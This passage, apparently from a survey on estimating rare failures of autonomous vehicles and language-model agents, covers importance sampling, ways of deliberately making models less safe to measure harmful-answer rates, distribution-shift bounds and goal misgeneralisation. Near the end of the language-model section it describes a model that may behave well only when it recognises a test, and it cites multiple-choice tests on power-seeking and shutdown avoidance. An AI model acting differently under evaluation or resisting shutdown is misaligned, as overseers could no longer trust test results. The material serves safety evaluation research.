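Traffic is harder to simulate efficiently because many vehicles each make a decision several times a second. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If testers altered every decision, the weights would vary so much that a few episodes would determine the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used recordings of human drivers to model how likely each manoeuvre is in each situation. In their test traffic, all vehicles follow this model except in the few moments when a crash with the tested car is possible within about a second. In those moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose a driver would cut in dangerously once in 10,000 such moments, and the network raises this to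 once in ten. The episode's weight then shrinks by a factor of 1,000 if the driver cuts in and grows by about 11% if not.

Training such a network is difficult because nearly all the data come from uneventful driving. In a simpler task, that of causing as many crashes as possible, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. It succeeded once the researchers removed the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3% of time steps.

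The table gives the number of tests needed for an estimate with a margin of error of 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
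| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

Feng and colleagues checked the method most thoroughly on the two-lane highway, where they also simulated 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic. The two estimates of the crash rate agreed within their margins of error, as did the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact. This is strong evidence that the method works there, but the check is less precise than one might expect from so many episodes. At the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per ten million episodes, the ordinary simulation contained only about 37 crashes, so a method that missed a tenth of all crashes could easily have produced an estimate that agreed.

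The speed-ups on the tracks are less certain. A real car drove there among virtual vehicles, and driving 20 million laps to check the result is impractical. The researchers also used simpler traffic models than in their simulations, because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover its ability to see them. The tests also did not vary the weather.

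The same research group has since used *TeraSim* (2025), an open-source traffic simulator, to extend the method to a simulated town with intersections and roundabouts. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. They adjusted the frequency of these errors until the simulated crashes matched real crash statistics. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. Since the researchers tuned the model to crash data, this match is weaker evidence of realism than a successful prediction would be.

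*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which again received the exact positions of other vehicles. In about 3,500 laps, the researchers estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This is an easy test of the method, because ordinary simulation can measure a rate of one crash every 330 miles. A system with a crash rate close to the human rate would be a better test.

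The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path around an encroaching vehicle and then stayed stuck. Autoware's developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. At an intersection, the car stopped on a green light for a vehicle facing a red one, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights.

Simulations can also make real tests more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) reconstructed real drives in a simulator and used the close match between the two to reduce random error in the real measurements. With the simulator, 138 real drives estimated the average nearest distance to other road users at intersections as precisely as 807 would have without it. The gain depends on how closely simulated and real results agree, and an average distance is much easier to measure than the frequency of a rare crash.

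### The coverage problem

All these estimates depend on coverage, the degree to which the tests reach every kind of situation in which the agent fails. Poor coverage is dangerous because the results may not show it. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a simple case in which failures lie on both sides of a bell curve and the tests concentrate on one side.

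For example, suppose the sideways wind on a drone follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the drone crashes if a gust from the left exceeds four standard deviations or a gust from the right exceeds three. Its true failure probability is about 138 in 100,000, nearly all of it due to gusts from the right. Suppose testers know only about the crashes caused by gusts from the left, so they centre their test winds on a gust of four standard deviations from that side. After 1,000 tests, they will typically get an estimate of about 3 in 100,000, with a standard error of only 7%. That estimate is 44 times too low, and fewer than one in 700 billion such tests would produce a crash from the right.

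Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor must have had good coverage, because undersampling any kind of failure would have made their estimates vary wildly. That reasoning is sound for their experiment, where they repeated the estimate many times and knew the true value. A tester with one set of results can't rely on it, since the large weights that would reveal poor coverage belong to failures that never appeared in the test. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models.

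Feng and colleagues ran into this problem in one version of their training, in which the network learned only from traffic it had generated. Crashes became more frequent as training went on, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate was below the true crash rate. This kind of training can't correct for crashes that the current traffic never produces, and it can even make hard-to-measure crashes less frequent. The researchers avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance at each critical moment.

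Coverage also depends on what the testers use as a guide to danger. Uesato and colleagues used weaker versions of the agent as their guide. Liu and colleagues estimated the danger of each manoeuvre from how a human driver would cope with it in the tested car's place. If a learned agent fails in a rare situation that a human would handle easily, their test traffic will produce that situation no more often than real traffic does.

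One safeguard is to draw half of the tests from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed 2, which limits how much a single surprising failure can distort the estimate. But the tests drawn from the profile detect unknown kinds of failure no faster than ordinary testing does, so the failure-free trial formula still determines how many of them are needed, however quickly the other half measures the failures testers already know about.

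A faster guarantee requires an assumption about where failures can lie. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region that contains all the failures, then estimate the probability of that region. This probability is an upper limit on the probability of failure, and a poor classifier makes the limit too high rather than too low. The guarantee holds if making a failing situation more extreme never makes it safe. That is plausible for a car with less and less room to brake, but it may not hold for a learned agent, which could crash in a moderate gust and survive a stronger one.

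Liu and colleagues' second test resembles a human driving examination and checks 14 skills, such as reacting to a vehicle that cuts in. Here they assume instead that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones, so 36 cases can represent every possible cut-in. Autoware.Universe passed on six of the 14 skills. Its roundabout fault gives reason to doubt this assumption, because the car got stuck only when the other vehicle was in a very particular position, and not with other merging vehicles.

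## Estimating rare failures of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model receives a prompt, which may contain instructions, files and web pages, and produces its next answer or command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time.

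These agents also have far more users than any drone or robotaxi fleet. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. The risk also accumulates over long tasks. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting something irreplaceable, this will happen in about one task in 1,000.

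Ordinary benchmarks are too small to detect rare failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, a hundredfold difference in failure rate. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions shows only that the failure probability is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a safety test can miss when it checks only one answer per prompt. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always used the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The corresponding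 figures were 1.6% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.3% and 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

### One prompt or many prompts

A fixed prompt c leads to a failure with probability q(c), taken over all the answers the model might give. The overall failure probability is the average of q(c) over the prompts that users send.

An agent could have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt, or it could always fail on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. The overall failure probability is the same, but in the second case anyone who discovers a bad prompt can cause a failure at will. A developer can also find and fix a failure tied to a specific prompt more easily than a tiny risk spread over all prompts.

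Measuring q(c) precisely for one prompt gives limited information about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change q(c) by several orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating to more prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test prompts to forecast the highest q(c) among the many more prompts that users will send. They first measure q for each test prompt, even if it is far too low for a failure to appear in a few answers. They then convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a straight line. If ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then

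ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, solve for ψ(n) at the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the result back to a probability.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a q of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a q of at least one in 10,000. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts then lowers the smallest expected −ln q by a third. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase lowers it by a third of its new value, so the highest q should be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 among 100,000. A developer could use this to foresee a serious failure that never occurred in testing.

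Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They computed the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular harmful sentence directly from the token probabilities. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

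The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most were much closer than that, the others must typically have missed by a factor of 1,000 or more. Many of these misses may matter little, because the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

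The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt receives one random answer. This chance could be high even when no single prompt had a high q. Forecasts made from 1,000 test prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average for sets of up to 500,000 prompts. The largest of these sets reused prompts from a pool of 100,000.

Two other experiments came closer to ordinary use. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the harmful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. In the other, they varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14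 on the questions that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does as an agent.

All these forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the main tests used, because the researchers needed true values to check the forecasts against. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would be a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but have not shown that it does.

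### Estimating the failure probability for one prompt

The forecast requires a value of q for each test prompt, and estimating q by ordinary sampling takes a lot of compute. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining precise estimates for a few prompts with Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. Several methods published in 2026 produce such estimates.

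Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing test answers from a version of the model made deliberately less safe. To make this version, they subtract the model's average internal activations on harmless examples from its average on harmful ones. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more common. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. To keep these weights from varying too much, they can blend the two models or return to the original after the first few tokens.

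*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* instead trains a copy of the model to make the failure more common, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. The training needs only a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, not examples of the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of the delete command.

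The weighted-ensemble method of Liu, Didier and colleagues leaves the model unchanged and resembles the splitting technique used in simulators. The model generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals so that the unfinished ones can be grouped by the model's internal activations. The method then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that unusual beginnings get more continuations. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is correct on average however the groups are formed.

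Other methods measure a failure under conditions where it is common and extrapolate to conditions where it is rare. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) mixes the token scores of a model with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. It measures how often several mixtures comply with a harmful request, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extends it to estimate the original model's rate.

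In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) get their less safe version by reversing fine-tuning, the additional training that made the failure rare. For every possible next token, they compute how much fine-tuning changed its log-probability, then shift it back by more than that amount. In their main example, fine-tuning had taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in a way that takes the same time whether or not the codes match. A failure is an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

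To choose how far to push, the researchers measure how much the model's output distribution has changed, which doesn't require anyone to judge the answers. At the chosen strength, 124 of 1,024 programs had the flaw. The token probabilities of those 124 programs also show how quickly the failure rate changes with strength. If s is this slope and d is the distance back to the fine-tuned model, then

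estimated failure probability = (124 / 1,024) × e^(−s × d)

The table compares the tests of these methods. Each saving is relative to ordinary sampling, but the tests used different tasks and accuracy targets, so the savings cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Lowest rate tested | Source of the true rates | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | 313 harmful requests, five models | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers per request | 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
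| Iterative unalignment | 319 events, mostly the appearance of a given token, two small models | About 1 in a billion | Mostly sums of token probabilities | Over 800 times less computing for events rarer than 1 in 10 million |
| Weighted ensemble | Toxic stories from a very small model | About 1 in 80,000 | About a million stories | About 2 times fewer stories |
| Mixed models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Harmful requests that 100 answers had not shown to be risky | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 answers per request | Up to 30 times fewer answers |
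| Reversed fine-tuning (Reichherzer and colleagues) | 41 failure rates in short programs | A few in 100,000 | Direct counts of at least five failures | 1,024 judged answers instead of up to hundreds of thousands |

Iterative unalignment was tested against the most reliable true rates. The researchers could read the target token's probability at each position in an ordinary output, so even outputs without the token contributed to the total. For the rarest single-token events, this gave reference values with a standard error of about 1%. On the smaller model, 128 outputs per estimate after training were typically enough to come within a factor of 15 of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. But a particular token is rarely a failure in itself, and the method did less well on more complex events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, it reduced computing by at most a factor of 11 compared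 with ordinary sampling. For the most common of these events, it needed about 150 times as much computing because of the training.

The results of weighted ensembles depended heavily on how the groups were formed. With random groups, 91% of runs found no toxic story. With the best groupings, the average over 40 runs was within a few per cent of the reference rate, but the standard deviation of single runs was about 1.6 times that rate, so one run would have been a poor guide. The method also did well on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, though failures were not very rare for the requests shown in the main comparison, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%.

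Reichherzer and colleagues' extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 rates. They also used the same amplified programs for importance sampling, which gave an estimate about 77 times too low in one task with a true failure rate of 12 in 100,000. None of the failing programs in the direct count had appeared among the amplified failures. This is the coverage problem again, and the 95% interval did not account for it, since even its upper end was 50 times too low. Extrapolation was only 31% too high in that task, but it was about eight times too low in another and five times too high in a third.

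The studies disagree about which approach is best. Pernice and Aranguri found that extrapolation worked better than importance sampling, while Reichherzer and colleagues found importance sampling slightly more accurate on short expressions, where failures take only one form. Each team tested the methods on its own tasks, and Pernice and Aranguri drew their importance samples directly from the less safe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to stabilise the weights.

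None of these five tests used an agent that works with tools over a long task. Importance sampling should still be possible for such agents, because the original and altered models face the same files and websites, so the probabilities of these cancel out of the weight. But the weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios for every token the agent writes. If the models differ by 10% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of almost 200 million. Weighted ensembles avoid this problem but require copying the agent's surroundings partway through a task, which is easy with a test computer but impossible with a real bank account.

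### Why the estimates are hard to score

The usual measures of error work badly for comparing estimators of tiny probabilities. Suppose the true probability is one in a billion. By squared error, estimates of zero and of ten in a billion both look almost perfect. Dividing the error by the true probability before squaring gives the estimate of zero an error of 1 and the other an error of 81. A method that always returned zero would then have a lower error than one that was often ten times too high, although zero is the more dangerous mistake. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, this measure showed the greatest improvement on an event for which the estimates were among the worst, because most of them were too low.

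The average can also depend on a few huge overestimates that may not occur in 100 repetitions. The paper therefore measures each estimate's error in orders of magnitude, counting an estimate of zero as an infinite error. It reports the error that 95% of estimates stay within.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, wanted a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is. For a true probability q and an estimate p, their loss is

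loss = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The loss penalizes underestimates more than equally large overestimates if α is above about 1.5, and less if α is below that. With α = 2 and a negligible ε, the loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting anything but their best estimate.

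The choice of α can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating how often a small language model's most likely next token is a given rare one, over random inputs. Their own method, which applies splitting to the network's internal activations, did better in two of three models when under- and overestimates were penalised about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalised much more. Both methods work without finding an input that causes the rare output. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* favours this approach because there are far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

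No scoring rule helps if the true rate is uncertain. Measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% by ordinary sampling takes about 100 billion outputs. The weighted-ensemble study's reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its standard error is about 28%. An average within 1% of that rate therefore does not demonstrate 1% accuracy. A request that leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 times has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers in Angell and colleagues' reference sample. Researchers can check estimates precisely for artificial events, such as the appearance of a token, but much less precisely for the failures people care about.

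### Unspecified failures, irregular tails and recognised tests

Evaluators must define failure before they can estimate its probability. For text, they often use a second model to judge each answer, and its errors limit what the estimate can show. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured failure rate of a perfectly safe agent will be about one in 10,000. A judge that overlooks a whole kind of harm will leave those failures out of the estimate.

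Definitions of failure also change as people discover new kinds of harm. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested the effect of such a change by lowering the threshold at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused their old samples, two methods that steer the model towards the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low. Weighted ensembles stayed within 14% of the true rate because their samples included stories written by the original model. Developers who expect to revise their definitions therefore have a reason to prefer weighted ensembles, but reused samples help little with a kind of failure that never occurred in them.

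Extrapolation also assumes that failures become more likely in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that Jones and colleagues' method usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it when the test misses a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the same case as a mixture of two distributions, with only the common one in the test. Suppose one task in 10,000 asks an agent to move an old database, and the agent destroys records in a fifth of those tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary tasks, but 100,000 tasks in use would include about ten database moves, and the agent would destroy records in about two of them.

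Extrapolating from a less safe model carries a similar risk. A reader commenting on Pernice and Aranguri's article imagined a model that uses one insult once in 100,000 answers and another once in a million. If the less safe version uses only the rarer insult, mixing in more of that version makes only that insult more common. The extrapolated rate is then about one in a million, when the true combined rate is 11 in a million. Pernice and Aranguri note that they only observed the straight-line relationship and that it may not hold elsewhere.

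A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Reichherzer and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI's 2026 system card, GPT-6 Astra made no attempt to circumvent an automatic review. Such a result alone cannot show whether a model never does this or avoids it only in tests. Importance weights do not correct for this problem, because they adjust for how testers sampled the answers, not for how test prompts differ from real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use, which would also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

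## Whether test evidence carries over to new conditions

A failure rate measured under one distribution of situations gives no information about situations outside it unless testers add an assumption. Suppose two versions of a delivery drone land identically on concrete, asphalt and grass, but one crashes on every glass roof. A test on only those three surfaces gives the same results for both versions, however long it runs, so no one can tell from the results which version was tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar theorem about training. Two tasks can have identical training data and still require different answers on other inputs, so no method that learns only from those data can guarantee a low error rate on both tasks.

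### Two bounds on the failure rate in use

One possible assumption limits how much the conditions differ. Let Q(x) be the probability of situation x in testing and P(x) its probability in use. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

d = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Let P and Q be the probability distributions of situations in testing and in use. The total variation distance between them, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of situations. The situations in which the agent fails are one such set, so its failure rates in testing and in use differ by at most d.

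Suppose the drone crashes on one test landing in a million, and that in use 99% of landings follow the test distribution and 1% are of kinds the test never included. Then d is 1%, and the bound on the crash rate in use is about 1%, which is 10,000 times the test rate. The drone would reach this bound if it crashed on every landing of an untested kind.

Testing the missing 1% of landings separately would lower the bound. Because these landings are rare, a crash rate of one in 10,000 among them adds only one in a million to the overall rate. About 30,000 clean landings would support that rate at 95% confidence under the failure-free trial formula, compared with three million for the original claim. But the engineers must first find out which kinds of landings are missing.

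*MMLA* (2026), which proves the bound for losses in general, shows that the difference between two agents' results can change by up to 2d between testing and use, twice as much as a single agent's result can. If one drone beats another by less than 2d in testing, the other could do better in use.

The second bound applies when no situation is more than k times as common in use as in testing. Each term of the sum of P(x) × F(x) is then at most k times the corresponding term for the test, so the failure rate in use is at most k times the test rate.

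The inland and coastal depots described earlier illustrate the difference between the two bounds. Strong gusts are 30 times as common at the coastal depot as at the inland one, so k is 30.

| Change from testing to use | Failure rate in testing | Bound from the distance d | Bound from the ratio k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gusts rise from 1% to 30% of landings | 1.1 in a million | 29% | 33 in a million |
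| 1% of landings are of kinds never tested | 1 in a million | 1% | None |

The actual rate at the coastal depot was about 30 in a million, so the k-fold bound is very close and the distance bound is too loose to be useful. If the new conditions include untested kinds of landing, k is infinite and only the distance bound applies. Testers can combine the two by applying the k-fold bound to most situations and adding the total share of those that exceed k.

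Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider computer systems that shut down nuclear reactors and have shown no failures in testing, so testers know only an upper limit on the failure rate. In their example, a system completes 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests cover five classes of event, and only six tests are of the rarest class. If the classes occur in the same proportions in use, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about one failure in 1,000 events. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of events in use, the limit rises 40-fold, to 4%, because six tests without a failure are compatible with a system that fails 39% of the time in that class. The tests can no longer rule out a failure rate that high, but they don't show that the system has become less reliable. Another 300 tests of the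 rarest class without a failure would lower the limit to 0.22%.

### When nobody knows how far conditions have moved

Both bounds depend on the distance between the test distribution and the real one, which testers seldom know. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses simulated runs to compute a region that will contain the real system's path with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds for every real distribution within a stated distance of the simulated one, so someone has to justify that distance. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) estimated it from data in one case as 0.129. At that distance, even a perfect test result can't guarantee a failure rate below 12.9% in use.

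Safety-critical claims would need a far smaller distance between test conditions and actual use, and measuring such a small distance is as hard as testing the agent. To show at 95% confidence that untested kinds of situation make up less than one in a million, engineers would have to examine about three million situations from actual use, and they could run the agent in those situations instead.

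An agent's own actions can also change the input distribution. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes this problem in power grids, where a fast learned model predicts which single equipment failures could overload the rest of the network. Operators can use past data to set a threshold for safely skipping the full calculation. But if a learned controller then runs the grid closer to its limits, the same predicted score corresponds to a higher actual risk. Correcting for the change would require the ratio of new to old probabilities, which is unknown. The paper instead proposes checking a fresh sample from the grid while the controller is running it.

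These bounds describe the worst case, and a moderate change often does much less harm. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a method that lets a robot decline to act when its options look unsafe, with a target of at most 5% safety violations. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and between 3.8% and 4.4% under three changes, including a switch to another set of tasks. The rate rose to 8.7% when noise exceeded the range used to set up the method, and to 11.2% with still more noise. The paper recommends setting up the method with a slightly wider range than engineers expect in use. This is sensible for a quantity they can measure, such as noise, but doesn't help with changes they haven't thought of.

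### New levels of the same game

Video games with computer-generated levels let researchers control exactly what an agent has seen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

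In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order, as in a traditional video game. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which looked like ordinary progress. Shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. Testing an agent only on its training levels may therefore measure how well it has memorized them.

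New Procgen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so they are unfamiliar to the agent but still in-distribution. A tester can draw as many as needed and apply the failure-free trial formula to them. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the standard test, training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on later ones.

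Recent work on language models suggests that the variety of training problems matters more than their number. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on growing collections of problem generators, each able to produce unlimited problems whose answers a program can check. Models trained on more kinds of problem did better on 50 kinds they had not seen, and the paper concludes that more problems of the same kinds would not have been enough.

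Robot benchmarks have begun to include deliberate changes in conditions. According to *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the original LIBERO benchmark tested robots under conditions very similar to those they were trained in. The new version makes some changes before an episode begins and keeps them fixed, and makes others while the robot is working. A robot that can handle a cup that is heavier from the start may still fail if someone moves the cup while the robot is reaching for it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to state which combinations of changes they tested and to claim robustness only for those.

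### Agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

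*CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. In these levels, "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. More levels of the same kind would not give it one. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, only slightly above the 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how often an agent picks up the coin in passing.

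Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of skill. They argue that it can be more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach harmful situations that an incompetent one never would. It can also mislead a tester who measures only skill. The agents in their study passed the test under the new conditions when scored by the number of obstacles they avoided.

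The agents went for the coin much more reliably when even 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Agents in a maze game needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese near the upper right corner, and they kept heading for the corner unless the area where the cheese appeared in training was quite large.

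In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explained why a few unusual training levels may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal and a wrong goal call for different behaviour on one training level in 1,000, and the reward per level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 in average reward per level, and training may stop before it removes such a small loss. In their experiments with random training levels, agents learned the wrong goal unless the two goals called for different behaviour on about 10% of levels in two games and about 1% in a third.

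They compared this with training that favours levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so the training algorithm picks such levels more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The best version used a program that supplied the true best reward for each level, and it worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Such a program is seldom available for real tasks. In the most complex game, one method that had to estimate the best reward from past attempts did worse than random selection.

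These methods can only use situations that the level generator or its editing program can produce. The researchers also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, but a correct reward may be hardest to ensure for situations that nobody foresaw.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history can predict its behaviour outside the training distribution. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings, some with shapes or a colour that no agent had seen in training. The choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairings correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 90% of the rest.

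Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the second did not reward them. A developer who retrains an agent for a new task may therefore leave in place an old goal that shows only in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts the agents' choices with good accuracy from their training history. This is promising, but the model predicts average preferences in small mazes, and a safety claim requires the probability of a rare failure.

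It is also hard to predict which features an agent will rely on. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched only in colour, 89% of the time.

### From simulator to world

A simulator can differ from the real world in many small ways, such as the friction of a wheel or the delay of a camera. Engineers often address this with domain randomisation, which draws the simulator's settings at random from a wide range for each training episode. The agent has to learn a policy that works across the whole range, and if the real values lie within it, the real world is one more variation of the simulator.

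Randomised tests can give only a weak guarantee about how often an agent will fail in use. Suppose testers vary six settings independently, each over a range ten times as wide as the one found in real drones. Even if the values are evenly spread, the combinations found in real drones are a million times as common in use as in the test. If the agent fails one test in a million, the k-fold bound then gives no guarantee, because all the failures could lie among the realistic combinations. Engineers can reasonably think this unlikely, but they are then relying on a judgement about how the agent behaves as well as on the test. Randomisation also cannot cover an effect that the simulator leaves out.

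One of the best-known successes combined a simulator with real-world measurements. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that relies only on its own camera and motion sensors. A policy trained purely in simulation performs poorly on a real drone unless someone corrects the simulator's errors. The researchers therefore flew the drone on the real track while an external camera system recorded its exact position. They measured how the drone's movements and its own position estimates differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further.

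Swift then raced three human champions on that track, a 75-metre lap with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races because it collided with the opponent's drone, four because it hit a gate, and two because it flew more slowly. Collisions therefore accounted for losses in about a third of its races. That rate is acceptable in a sport where crashes are common, but a delivery company could not use a drone that crashed that often.

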